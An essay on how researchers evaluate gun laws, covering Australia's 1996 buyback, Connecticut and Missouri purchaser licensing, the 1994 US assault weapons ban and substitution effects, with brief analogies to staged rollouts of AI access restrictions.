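American researchers often compare states that adopted a law at different times, an approach that *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) describes in detail. Lee and Suardi thought this kind of comparison was impossible in Australia because every state had adopted the same rules. In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Leigh and Neill (2010) instead compared states and territories by how many guns their residents handed in. Tasmanians handed in 7,302 guns per 100,000 residents, while people in the Australian Capital Territory handed in 1,698. If the buyback reduced gun deaths, those deaths should have fallen most where owners gave up the most guns per resident.

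Leigh and Neill compared average death rates in 1990–95 with those in 1998–2003 in all eight states and territories. From the differences they estimated the effect of removing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, roughly the national figure:

| Outcome | Estimated change in deaths a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm suicide | −376 | −582 to −170 |
| All suicide | −28 | −1,230 to +1,173 |
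| Firearm homicide | −31 | −172 to +110 |

Leigh and Neill first estimated that gun suicides fell by 74%. In a second analysis, which used yearly data from 1968 to 2006, their estimates ranged from 45% to 78%. Earlier trends do not seem to explain the fall, because before 1995 gun suicides had been rising faster in the states that later gave up more guns. The homicide estimates are much less certain, and in the yearly data they were no longer statistically significant once Leigh and Neill allowed for the Port Arthur deaths.

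The estimated effect on all suicides is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from more than a thousand lives saved each year to more than a thousand lost. Leigh and Neill doubt that many people switched methods, partly because the rise in non-gun suicides just after the law was mainly in states where people had surrendered few guns. But they acknowledge that their data cannot rule out complete substitution. Gun suicides were a small share of all suicides, so ordinary variation in the rest could hide even a large effect.

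A fall of 74% is also surprisingly large for a programme that removed a fifth of the guns. Leigh and Neill favour the explanation that states with many guns had also had weak laws, so the agreement tightened the laws in those states as well as reducing the number of guns. If so, the estimate measures the combined effect of the buyback, licensing and storage rules.

The method assumes that all the states would have followed the same path if they had lost the same share of guns. Leigh and Neill could test parts of this assumption and found that earlier gun ownership explained most of the differences in how many guns people surrendered. But with only eight states, one unusual state can change the result a lot, and the margins of error are unreliable.

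A comparison between types of gun supports the same conclusion. The agreement applied mainly to rifles and shotguns, because Australia already restricted handguns. Between 1990–95 and 1998–2003, the suicide rate with rifles and shotguns fell by 52% and the homicide rate by 58%, while the handgun rates rose by 18% and 72%. The handgun numbers are small (34 homicides in the first period and 64 in the second), and some of the rise may reflect better recording, since deaths by an unspecified type of gun fell steeply. Some killers may also have switched to handguns. Even so, rifle and shotgun homicides fell by 130, more than four times the rise in handgun homicides.

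### New Zealand and a synthetic Australia

New Zealand seems an obvious comparison for Australia. Its government sat on the council of police ministers that drew up the agreement but chose not to adopt it. In a 2011 study of mass shootings in the two countries, McPhedran and Baker noted that New Zealand had also had none since 1997, although the guns Australia had banned were still legal there. They took this as evidence against the claim that the ban had stopped mass shootings.

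But New Zealand has only about a fifth of Australia's population. Even at Australia's old rate per person, a mass shooting would be expected there only every seven years or so, and a gap of 12 years would occur by chance nearly one time in five. In March 2019, a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and the same comparison now appeared to favour the Australian ban. Because one event could reverse the conclusion, it was never well supported. Lee and Suardi had already rejected New Zealand as a counterfactual because its population and environment were too different.

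Two later studies compared Australia with a synthetic control built from many countries instead of with a single neighbour. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* summarises one that drew on 28 countries. That study found a significant fall in homicide but no significant change in suicide, nearly the reverse of what Leigh and Neill found. To check the method, the researchers applied it to road deaths, which a gun law should not affect, and found no change.

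They attributed the lack of an effect on suicide to the programme's focus on military-style rifles and shotguns. This is hard to reconcile with the guns that owners surrendered. In Victoria, the only state to publish a breakdown, nearly half were .22 calibre rifles, which are light, and almost all the others were shotguns.

The second study, *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow, 2023), estimated substantial reductions in both gun homicide and gun suicide. Like the first, it assumes that the chosen mix of countries would have continued to track Australia without the law. A close match before 1996 makes this more believable, but it doesn't rule out a later change that affected only Australia, such as new funding for suicide prevention.

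### Seattle and Vancouver

Confounding is hard to remove from comparisons between countries because two countries with different gun laws may also differ in poverty, policing, drug markets, medical care and how officials record deaths. A researcher comparing two countries has only two data points, too few for any statistical adjustment to separate half a dozen explanations.

The best-known attempt to get around the problem compared two cities that seemed alike. *Handgun Regulations, Crime, Assaults, and Homicide* (Sloan, Kellermann and colleagues, 1988) studied Seattle and Vancouver, which is about 140 miles away in Canada and had much stricter handgun rules. The cities had similar incomes, unemployment, and rates of burglary and robbery. From 1980 to 1986, the risk of homicide, adjusted for age and sex, was 63% higher in Seattle. Almost all of the excess came from handgun killings, which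 were 4.8 times as common there, while killings without guns were about equally common in both cities.

This is what one would expect if handguns made violence deadlier. Critics replied with the homicide rates by ethnic group:

| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | Seattle | Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Black | 36.6 | 9.5 |
| Hispanic | 26.9 | 7.9 |
| Asian | 15.0 | 4.1 |
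| Indigenous | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| Whole city | 11.3 | 6.9 |

White residents made up more than three-quarters of the population in both cities and faced almost the same risk in each. White people in Seattle could also buy handguns, so the critics argued that some other difference must explain the gap, such as poverty or segregation that affected minorities more severely in Seattle.

The cities' different ethnic mixes explain little of the gap by themselves. If each group in Seattle had had Vancouver's rate, Seattle's overall rate would have been about 7.4, far below its actual 11.3. Most of the gap arose because Black, Hispanic and Asian residents were killed at much higher rates in Seattle than in Vancouver. Handguns could be part of the reason, if they do the most damage where violence is already common. But so few Black and Hispanic people lived in Vancouver that the rate for each group there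 is based on roughly one killing in seven years. The table therefore undermines the original conclusion but does not establish the critics' alternative.

The study also began after Canada had tightened its gun laws in the late 1970s, so it cannot show whether the gap already existed. Elsewhere along the border, Centerwall (1991) compared Canadian provinces with neighbouring American states, where handguns were several times as common, and found no consistent difference in total homicide. A researcher could therefore support either side by choosing which neighbours to compare.

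Reviewing more countries helps only if the underlying studies are sound. In *What Do We Know About the Association Between Firearm Legislation and Firearm-Related Injuries?*, Santaella-Tenorio and colleagues (2016) examined 130 studies from ten countries and found that, in some countries, passing several restrictions at once was associated with fewer gun deaths. This association cannot show which restriction mattered, and the same problem arises when American states pass several laws together. They also warn that many results depended on the choice of statistical model, and that most studies compared whole populations and so could not show whether the people affected by a law were the ones whose risk changed.

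A summary of many studies can also hide differences between outcomes. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* objects to a later review that reported Australian gun homicides and gun suicides together, because a ban on semi-automatic rifles might reduce one without affecting the other. Leigh and Neill disagree with the 28-country study on this point.

### After Bondi Beach

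On 14 December 2025, a father and son shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father held a gun licence and legally owned six firearms. Within days, the federal government announced the largest buyback since 1996. New South Wales limited most licence holders to four guns and farmers to ten. In January 2026, the federal parliament passed a law to set up the buyback, tighten imports and strengthen background checks.

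The attack shows that the 1996 system could not prevent every mass shooting, but the system may still have prevented some. Nobody knows how many would have happened without it.

Officials can already count the guns that owners surrender and the licences that police refuse or cancel. These counts show whether the new rules are operating, but measuring the effect on deaths will take much longer. Australia recorded 32 gun homicides in 2004. If the yearly number is still about 30, a law that prevented a fifth of them would save six lives a year, but the count varies by about that much from year to year by chance alone. Mass shootings are rarer still, so several years without one would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

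The design of the buyback affects how much anyone can learn from it. Comparing areas within a country removes the effects of whatever they share, such as a recession, a national suicide-prevention campaign or a change in how officials classify deaths. Comparing countries does not remove these effects, and a before-and-after study of one country cannot separate them from the effects of the law. Leigh and Neill's result on gun suicide therefore deserves more weight than the other Australian findings, even though it covers few states.

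Leigh and Neill asked the government for buyback figures from smaller areas, but no systematic records existed. Police could fill that gap this time by recording the postcode of every gun they collect. Similarly, an AI developer that cuts off all users of a model on the same day can only compare outcomes before and after. If it starts with some regions or customer groups and records how much access each loses, it will also have a comparison group.

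## Handgun purchase licences in Connecticut and Missouri

Differences in gun law between American states allow comparisons within one country, which were mostly unavailable in Australia. Connecticut began requiring a licence to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri abolished a similar requirement in 2007. Researchers can therefore test whether gun deaths then fell in Connecticut and rose in Missouri, relative to states that did not change their rules.

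### What a licence adds to a check at the counter

Federal law requires a background check on anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer. The dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI, which looks for a felony conviction, a domestic violence order or anything else that bars the person from owning a gun. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports that the search normally takes minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to check buyers, but 21 states and Washington, D.C., require checks for most private handgun sales.

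Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer must apply for a licence before buying the gun. Villarreal, Barnhorst and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Purchaser Licensing*, recommend that such a law require an application in person, fingerprints, a thorough background check, safety training and a waiting period. Eleven states and Washington, D.C., license buyers, but only five of those states and D.C. have all these requirements. Connecticut, where the best-known evidence for licensing comes from, is not one of the five.

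A licensing law also blocks the sale until the background check is finished, whereas a dealer running a check at the counter can sell the gun if the FBI takes longer than three days. Dylann Roof bought the handgun with which he killed nine people at a Charleston church in 2015 after such a delay, even though he had admitted to drug possession and should have failed the check. According to Connecticut Public's *Study*, dealers sold 4,170 guns to prohibited buyers in the same way in 2016.

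The extra time lets police check state and local records as well as the federal system. Cassandra Crifasi, a Johns Hopkins researcher who has worked on many of the licensing studies, told Connecticut Public that some records reach the FBI late and others never do. A licence requirement may also deter people from buying guns for someone else, since they would first have to give the police their name and perhaps their fingerprints.

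### Building a synthetic Connecticut

Connecticut's law required handgun buyers to take a safety course and obtain a licence, whether they bought from a shop or a private seller. It also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21. An estimate of the law's effect therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

Rudolph and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in 2015, using a synthetic control. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes the method. The researchers began with 39 states that had no handgun purchase licence law between 1984 and 2005. A computer then chose a weight for each state, with zero allowed, so that the weighted average matched Connecticut before its law. After the law took effect, Connecticut's gun homicide rate was 40% below that average.

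The 40% is therefore the gap between the gun homicide rates of Connecticut and the mix, although news reports often wrongly describe it as a fall from Connecticut's own earlier rate. If the mix had five gun homicides per 100,000 people and Connecticut had three, the estimate would be a 40% reduction even if Connecticut's rate had been three before the law.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers ran placebo tests. They pretended that each comparison state had adopted the law, built a synthetic version of that state, and measured the gap between the two. If the 40 states were ranked at random, Connecticut would have a one in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of having the largest gap. The number of comparison states limits how small this probability can be. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, which examined suicides among young people after Missouri's repeal, had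 only 13 comparison states. Even if Missouri ranked first of the 14, the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The choice of comparison states also affects the size of the estimate. Rudolph and colleagues found a smaller reduction in a difference-in-differences analysis without the weights. The weighted mix of states should be the better comparison, because it resembled Connecticut more closely before the law. But most of the weight fell on Rhode Island, which has so few killings that a couple of bad years there can make Connecticut's law look more effective.

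### How the estimates moved

Later studies covered more years. In *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) built synthetic controls for both states from yearly data for 1985 to 2017. The table lists their results, as reported in OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, alongside other estimates from Villarreal and colleagues and Connecticut Public.

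| Change in the law | Outcome | Other estimates | McCourt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts, 1995 | Gun homicide | −40% (first ten years) | −28% (1996–2017) |
| Connecticut adopts, 1995 | Gun suicide | −15% (first ten years) | −33% (1996–2017) |
| Missouri repeals, 2007 | Gun homicide | +25% (first five years); +17% to +27% (to 2016) | +47% (to 2016) |
| Missouri repeals, 2007 | Gun suicide | +16% (first five years) | +23.5% (to 2016) |

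Every estimate is in the direction that supporters of licensing would predict, but the sizes vary widely. The estimated reduction in Connecticut homicides is 40% in the study covering the first ten years and 28% in the study covering 22. If the two studies were otherwise alike, and the expected number of killings was the same each year, these figures would imply a reduction of only about 18% over the last twelve years. Either the law's effect faded or the first decade's reduction was partly due to chance.

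Another law may partly explain why the suicide estimate more than doubled. In 1999, Connecticut passed a law that lets police temporarily remove guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others, and police later used it more often. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* also lists a study by Gius, who built a synthetic Connecticut to test the 1999 law and found that it reduced homicide. Gius and McCourt's team may have attributed some of the same prevented deaths to different laws.

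Two estimates of the repeal's effect on gun homicide in Missouri, both using data through 2016, differ by a factor of about two. Hasegawa, Webster and Small estimated an effect of 17% to 27% by comparing Missouri separately with states that had higher and lower gun homicide rates before the repeal. If national events affect violent and peaceful states differently, the true effect should lie between the two results. The higher estimate, 47%, comes from comparing Missouri with a single weighted mix of other states. Both estimates cover the surge in killings in St Louis after police shot Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson in 2014, and neither method can fully separate that surge from the effect of the repeal.

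In 2007, Missouri also expanded the right to use deadly force against intruders. Stand-your-ground laws go further than this change did, and RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that they increase homicides. The repeal may therefore have caused only part of the rise.

A synthetic control that closely matches a state before a law changes may still be a poor comparison afterwards. In the study of young people's suicides, synthetic Missouri tracked the real state well on most measures. But among young adults, the rate of suicide without a gun rose above the synthetic rate in 2006, the year before the repeal, so something other than the licence had already begun to affect that group.

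Still, the two states together are better evidence than either alone. Connecticut may have passed its law when violence was already falling, in which case researchers could mistake the existing decline for the law's effect. That wouldn't explain why gun deaths rose in Missouri after the state repealed its law. A sceptic would need a second explanation for Missouri, such as a tendency for states to loosen gun laws when violence is rising. If Missouri had simply become more violent, homicides without guns would probably have risen too, but Webster and colleagues, who made the 25% estimate, found that they did not rise after the repeal.

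Studies that pool many states give smaller effects. One study, cited by Villarreal and colleagues, linked licensing to 11% fewer gun homicides in urban counties from 1984 to 2015. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (2024), which covers 1976 to 2022, linked licensing to an 18.3% lower gun homicide rate across states and found no reduction from background checks at the point of sale alone. The 2024 study does not claim to have shown cause and effect, because states with falling homicide may be more likely to adopt licences. It also relies on difference-in-differences, which gave far too many false positives in Schell and colleagues' simulation.

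An effect of 10% to 20%, which would still be large for a gun law, is more plausible than one of 40%, because the larger estimates come from single states and vary with the method used.

### Wider checks without a licence

Several studies have found no clear sign that extending background checks to private sales reduces deaths, as it should if the checks were what made licences work. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues examined California, which in 1991 extended checks to private sales and barred people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours from buying guns. They found no net effect on gun homicide or gun suicide over the next ten years. Kagawa and colleagues examined Indiana and Tennessee, which repealed their wider checks in 1998, and found no clear rise in gun homicide or gun suicide.

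These laws date from the 1990s, when official records were much less complete, and a check can't stop a buyer whose conviction is missing from the database. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* tested this explanation with newer laws and again found no clear effect. It concludes that extending checks to private sales, as states now do it, is not enough to reduce gun homicide significantly. Poor records are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

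Low compliance may also help explain null results. If private sellers obey a new background check law, the number of checks should rise. In a separate study, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues found that checks rose by 22% to 34% in Delaware, depending on the type of gun, but found no overall change in Colorado or Washington. Many sellers in those two states may have ignored the law, and police have few ways to detect private sales made without a check. A null result in such a state is weak evidence about whether checks work when people carry them out, though it is still a fair test of the law as the state enforced it.

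Nobody knows exactly how many sales the wider laws should affect. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (2026) cites surveys suggesting that people acquire 28% to 43% of guns from someone other than a licensed dealer, but says no reliable measure of private transfers exists. Without one, researchers can't calculate what share of sellers comply.

Some of the researchers behind these null results had earlier found benefits from licensing, and they suggested that the licence explained the difference. NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, ridiculed this explanation and pointed out that RAND, in its first edition, had considered only two studies of licensing and violent crime, both by members of the same team, and had rated the evidence inconclusive. The objection had some merit in 2018, because researchers can nearly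 always find a difference between two states once they know the results.

McCourt and colleagues later applied one method to both kinds of law, which allows a fairer comparison. Maryland, which had adopted wider checks on handgun sales without a licence, had 17.5% more gun homicides than its synthetic control from 1997 to 2013. Something else in Maryland probably pushed the rate up, since few people think that background checks cause murder. If an unrelated cause can produce a gap of 17.5%, it could also account for a good part of the 28% gap in Connecticut.

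Evidence on wider background checks is mixed. According to the 2026 study, four multistate analyses linked them to lower homicide rates, though one found the link only among African Americans. In a 2024 analysis of state laws, Schell and colleagues estimated that background check laws raise gun homicides by 7%, with a 95% interval from a 7% fall to a 23% rise. They estimated a 17% probability that the laws reduce gun homicides and an 84% probability that they reduce gun suicides.

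### Where offenders get their guns

Surveys of prisoners suggest a reason why checks on buyers might achieve little. In 2016 the US Justice Department asked a national sample of prisoners whether they had a gun during their offence and how they got it. Alper and Glaze (2019) report the answers in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*:

| Source of the gun | Share of prisoners who had one during the offence |
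|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43% |
| Family or friends, including gifts | 25% |
| Shop, pawn shop, gun show or other retail source | 10% |
| Theft | 6% |
| Other, such as found at the scene | 17% |

Only 7% of the prisoners said they had bought the gun from a licensed dealer under their own name. These are self-reports, and they leave out offenders whom the police never caught. But unless the answers are badly wrong, a control that stopped only direct retail purchases could affect about a tenth of these guns.

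This is hard to reconcile with a 28% fall in gun homicide. If killers get their guns in the same way as the prisoners in the survey, ten of every 100 gun killings involve a gun from a retail source. A licence that prevented all ten would also have to prevent 18 of the other 90. It would have to prevent more than 18 if some would-be killers who could no longer get a retail gun turned to the street market instead.

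Licensing can affect some of the other guns too, because the survey records only the last time a gun changed hands. Almost every gun on the street was first sold legally, and some got there because a person with a clean record bought one for somebody else. A licence requirement may deter that buyer, and where it covers private sales, it may also deter owners from selling to strangers. After Missouri repealed its requirement, the share of crime guns recovered by police in the state that Missouri dealers had originally sold rose, as one would expect if licensing had been limiting supply to criminals. However, guns last for decades and many were already in circulation, so a large effect on the street market within a few years would be surprising.

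*Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that crime guns in states with strict gun laws often come from states with lenient ones, especially nearby. It found fewer gun deaths both in states that require permits for all guns and in states near them, but it is a cross-sectional study, which RAND would exclude. If guns cross borders this way, Missouri's repeal may also have raised deaths in Kansas, and using Kansas as a comparison state would understate the harm.

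Police tracing records could settle much of this, since they link guns found at crime scenes to their first sale. Congress has blocked most researchers from the detailed records since 2003. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* says that before then, the data had shown how guns moved between states with strict and lenient laws, and which kinds of sale were likely to lead to guns reaching people barred from owning them.

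A person who buys a gun to attempt suicide may have a clean record and pass any check. A licence could still save their life by making them wait, or by making the purchase enough trouble that the crisis passes first. The prisoner survey is therefore no reason to doubt the suicide estimates.

### RAND's rating and what it rests on

In its announcement of the fifth edition, RAND says the new evidence gives "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce total and firearm homicides. The announcement does not give the evidence rating, but Napoletano reports it as "limited" for both outcomes, the lowest rating at which RAND finds evidence of an effect. RAND's use of "may" is consistent with that rating.

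Wider background checks have a higher evidence rating than licences. RAND found moderate evidence in its third edition that checks on private sales reduce total homicides, and Napoletano reports the same level in the fifth. This fits poorly with the view that licences work and checks alone do not. But checks could rank higher only because more states have adopted them, which gives researchers more to study.

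More studies of Connecticut and Missouri would add little to the case for licensing. Many of the existing ones come from Johns Hopkins researchers, some of whom also co-wrote the recommendations in Villarreal and colleagues. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but a study of a different state by a different team would be a stronger test. Researchers could study Delaware or Oregon, which have since adopted licences with all five recommended parts.

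Designers of any licence have to decide what happens when a check is late, which records the checker can see, and who makes sure that suppliers comply. Evaluators need to record these details and the date the rule began, or they can't tell whether the licence failed because the idea was wrong or because nobody followed the rule. They should also keep collecting the same data if the rule ends. Missouri is informative only because its deaths were recorded before and after the repeal. An AI company that drops an identity check could learn as much if it keeps measuring misuse in the same way.

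## The 1994 US assault weapons ban and what people use instead

Unlike a licence, which controls who may buy a gun, the US federal assault weapons ban controlled which guns anyone could buy. From September 1994 to September 2004, it banned certain semi-automatic guns, which fire once for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. It also banned most magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that held more than ten rounds.

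### Defining a weapon by its features

The fullest account of the law is *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation funded by the Justice Department. Congress banned 18 models and variations by name, along with any other semi-automatic that had two or more features from a list. For rifles with detachable magazines, the listed features were a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash hider and a grenade launcher. Federal officials eventually identified 118 models and variations that met the definition.

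Few of these features affect how a gun fires, so a maker could remove one or two and sell the gun legally. Intratec removed the threaded barrel and barrel shroud from its TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most often, and sold the result as the AB-10 ("AB" stood for "after ban"). Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash hider and bayonet mount. An early draft of the law would also have banned "substantial substitutes", but legislators dropped that clause to win more votes.

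Gun control advocates and opponents of the ban agreed that the rifles it left legal did the same job as the banned ones. The Violence Policy Center (2004), a gun control group that wanted a broader ban, said the industry had "made a mockery" of the ban and estimated that makers had produced more than a million assault weapons while it was in force. Opponents, who wanted no ban, argued that the listed features were largely cosmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

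The magazine limit restricted how many shots a person could fire before reloading, which matters in a shooting. It also covered many more guns than the ban on assault weapons themselves. In 1994, about 18% of civilian guns had a large magazine. Guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, while assault weapons made up about 2% in most studies.

### Why the old stock mattered

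The law exempted weapons and magazines made before it took effect. Americans already owned about 1.5 million assault weapons, and the gun industry estimated that there were at least 25 million large magazines. Importers legally brought in another 4.8 million old magazines by the end of 2000. Someone who bought a new, altered rifle could therefore legally fit it with an old 30-round magazine.

The debate in Congress increased the stock of assault weapons. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become valuable, and some prices rose by 50% or more during 1994. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice as many that year as their annual average over the previous five years. By 1996 prices had returned to about their earlier level. In its 2020 review, RAND found limited evidence that sales and prices generally rise before such a ban.

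Koper and colleagues expected the exemption to delay the ban's effects for years, until the old guns and magazines wore out, broke or became too expensive for most criminals. This problem is harder for restrictions on AI, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model can copy it for free and the copies never wear out.

### What the evaluation found

The best national data came from guns that police submitted to the federal government for tracing. Assault weapons fell from 5.4% of traced guns in 1992–93 to 1.6% in 2001–02, a drop of 70%.

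A change in how many guns police trace could produce much the same drop. Koper and colleagues imagine a police force that recovers 100 guns a year, including two assault weapons. At first it traces only 20, including one of the assault weapons, because those attract attention. Later it traces all 100. The share of assault weapons among traced guns falls from 5% to 2%, although criminals are using the same guns as before. Trace requests did grow, from about 42,000 in 1991 to 230,000 in 2002.

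Other evidence suggests that part of the decline was real. The share had been steady from 1990 to 1993, even though tracing was already growing, and it began to fall in the year of the ban. In years when police made fewer trace requests overall, requests for assault weapons fell three to six times as fast as the total. From 1994 to 1995, assault weapon requests fell by 19% nationally but by only 8% in states that already had their own bans. Police records from six cities, which don't depend on national tracing habits in the same way, showed declines of 17% to 72%.

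However, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines stayed steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four cities where Koper and colleagues could check. They could not clearly credit the ban with any of the national fall in gun violence, and concluded that the effects of renewing it would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement".

Simple arithmetic supports that conclusion. If assault weapons had disappeared and nobody had used another gun instead, gun crime would have fallen by about 2%. The best method in Schell and colleagues' simulation usually failed to detect a 3% effect, even with many states to compare. A magazine limit could do more. In one city, attackers fired more than ten shots in 3% of handgun shootings, and those shootings accounted for almost 5% of the victims. But a ten-round limit could not have saved all of those victims, because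 attackers could still have fired ten shots and then reloaded.

A ceiling like this can also help researchers detect confounding. In the first year of the ban, gun murders fell more than expected from earlier trends. The evaluators noticed that the fall was larger than the ban could plausibly have caused, so something else must have been reducing murders. A researcher who looked only at the size and timing of the fall might have called the ban a great success.

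### Mass shootings and RAND's two ratings

The ban could have had a larger effect on mass shootings. Koper and colleagues cite a count of 15 shootings between 1984 and 1993 that killed at least six people or wounded at least 12. In six of them, the attacker had an assault weapon or another semi-automatic with a large magazine.

Later studies disagree about whether the ban helped. DiMaggio and colleagues (2019) examined 44 mass shootings from 1981 to 2017 and found that the risk of death in one was about 70% lower while the federal ban was in force. They had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country, so anything else that was different about those ten years could explain the result. Koper's finding that criminals were still using plenty of large-capacity magazines during most of that period is a further reason for doubt.

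State laws allow a better comparison. Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) studied 69 shootings that each killed at least six people between 1990 and 2017. States without a limit on magazine capacity had more than twice the rate of such shootings and more than three times the rate of deaths from them. A Rockefeller Institute policy brief (2021) also describes magazine limits as promising, though for reducing the number of victims. It reports that assault weapons bans do not appear to affect how often mass public shootings occur.

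Sixty-nine shootings in 28 years is fewer than three a year for the whole country, so a few events in one large state can change the result. Researchers also define mass shootings differently, and RAND notes that the definitions vary enough to give inconsistent estimates of how common these shootings are and whether they are increasing. Attackers who use large magazines kill more people on average, but part of that difference may reflect intent, since someone who plans to kill many people is more likely to bring a large magazine.

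RAND rates bans on assault weapons and limits on magazines separately. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) quotes the fifth edition's findings:

| Outcome | Assault weapon bans | Magazine limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total and firearm homicides | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Mass shootings and deaths in them | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |

NRA-ILA presents these ratings as proof that both policies fail. An inconclusive rating can't show that a policy fails, and the limited rating suggests the opposite. The two columns differ as one would expect from what the laws restrict. RAND's Andrew Morral told CBS News that a magazine limit "does seem like it would reduce the number of bullets" someone can fire in a short time, while removing a rifle's bayonet mount doesn't change how fast it fires. But the evidence is still weak, and Rosanna Smart,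 also of RAND, pointed out in Governing's *What Does Research Say About Gun Policies That Really Work?* that California had a magazine limit when two mass shootings occurred there in three days in January 2023.

### Turning to another product

The altered guns are the most direct evidence of people switching to another product. Production figures show that they replaced banned rifles much more successfully than banned pistols:

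| Change in yearly US production | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols, then their altered versions | −80% | −35% |
| AR-15-type rifles, then their altered versions | −51% | +156% |

By 1999–2000, manufacturers were making about 25% more AR-15-type rifles than in the boom before the ban. Koper and colleagues suggest that most rifle buyers wanted the guns for hunting or target shooting and were content without the military features. Buyers of assault pistols were harder to satisfy, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. But total handgun production also fell by 47% in the first period, so part of the fall in assault pistol production came from weaker demand for handguns in general.

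Criminals used some of the altered guns too. Banned guns and their legal versions together fell from 5.4% of traced guns to 2.0%, while the banned guns alone fell to 1.6%. On these figures, altered versions replaced only about a tenth of the assault weapons that disappeared from traces. This probably underestimates substitution, perhaps by a lot, because a robber who couldn't find a TEC-9 could use an ordinary pistol with a large magazine, and the trace data would show one assault weapon fewer.

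Imported rifles were another alternative. After a 1989 rule blocked imports of some assault rifles, imports of legal foreign rifles that accepted military magazines rose from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993. The government stopped these imports too in 1998, and police traces of the guns fell by 30% over the next four years. Regulators can therefore block a substitute once they notice it, though in this case it took them nine years.

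People can also make guns at home. Until 2022, American companies could sell kits of nearly finished parts without a serial number or a background check, and buyers completed the guns with ordinary tools. According to the federal firearms agency, the ATF, police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. Part of the increase is probably due to police getting better at recognising and reporting them. It is also unclear from these figures how many owners would otherwise have bought a gun from a dealer, got a stolen one or gone without.

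A determined person can build a gun even in a country with very strict gun laws. In 2022 a man in Japan killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun. But very few people in Japan build guns, and the country has hardly any gun deaths. It is hard to predict how many people will go to the trouble of using a substitute just from knowing that one exists.

### Turning to another place

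When the federal ban expired in 2004, assault weapons went back on sale in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas but not in California, which kept its own ban. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, used this difference between the four states bordering Mexico to study violence in Mexico, where drug cartels get many of their guns from the United States.

Dube and colleagues compared Mexican municipalities near the three states without their own ban to those near California, before and after the federal ban expired. Between 2002 and 2006, homicides, gun homicides and seizures of crime guns all increased more near the three states. The increase in seizures makes it more likely that guns caused the additional killings. Killings rose most where local elections had become more competitive, particularly in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. Dube and colleagues think that competition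 had broken up informal agreements between cartels and long-established local governments, so the cartels had more reason to fight just as guns became easier to get.

The difference-in-differences design is vulnerable to any other change that affected the area near Texas and Arizona but not the area near California, such as a local war between cartels. An increase in gun seizures does not rule out such a war, because a cartel preparing for one would also buy more guns.

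If the result is right, a gun law can affect people in a country that did not pass it, and an evaluation that counted only American deaths would have missed part of what the federal ban achieved. It would also mean that buyers did not fully switch to buying in other states. Someone supplying Tijuana, just south of California, could have bought rifles in Arizona and driven them west. If enough suppliers had done so, violence would have increased as much near California as elsewhere, but distance apparently discouraged some of them. Those who did make the trip would have increased violence in the comparison area too, making the estimate too low.

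### Turning to another method

Suicide provides the best evidence on whether people switch methods, because officials record the method for nearly every death. Many young Israeli soldiers took their army rifles home at weekends until 2006, when the army required more of them to leave the rifles on base. Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that suicides in the army fell by about 40%, mostly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends. Weekday suicides did not change significantly.

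Most soldiers in a weekend crisis apparently neither used another method nor waited until they were back on base with a rifle. The army started a wider suicide prevention programme at about the same time, which could explain part of the fall. But a general programme should have reduced weekday suicides too, so the concentration of the fall at weekends suggests that keeping rifles on base reduced suicides. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the whole army had only a few dozen suicides a year.

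Britain's gas supply is a much larger case. Gas made from coal contained carbon monoxide, and in the early 1960s it accounted for about two-fifths of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then moved to cheaper sources that contained little or none of the poison, for reasons that had nothing to do with suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, give the figures:

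| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| By all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

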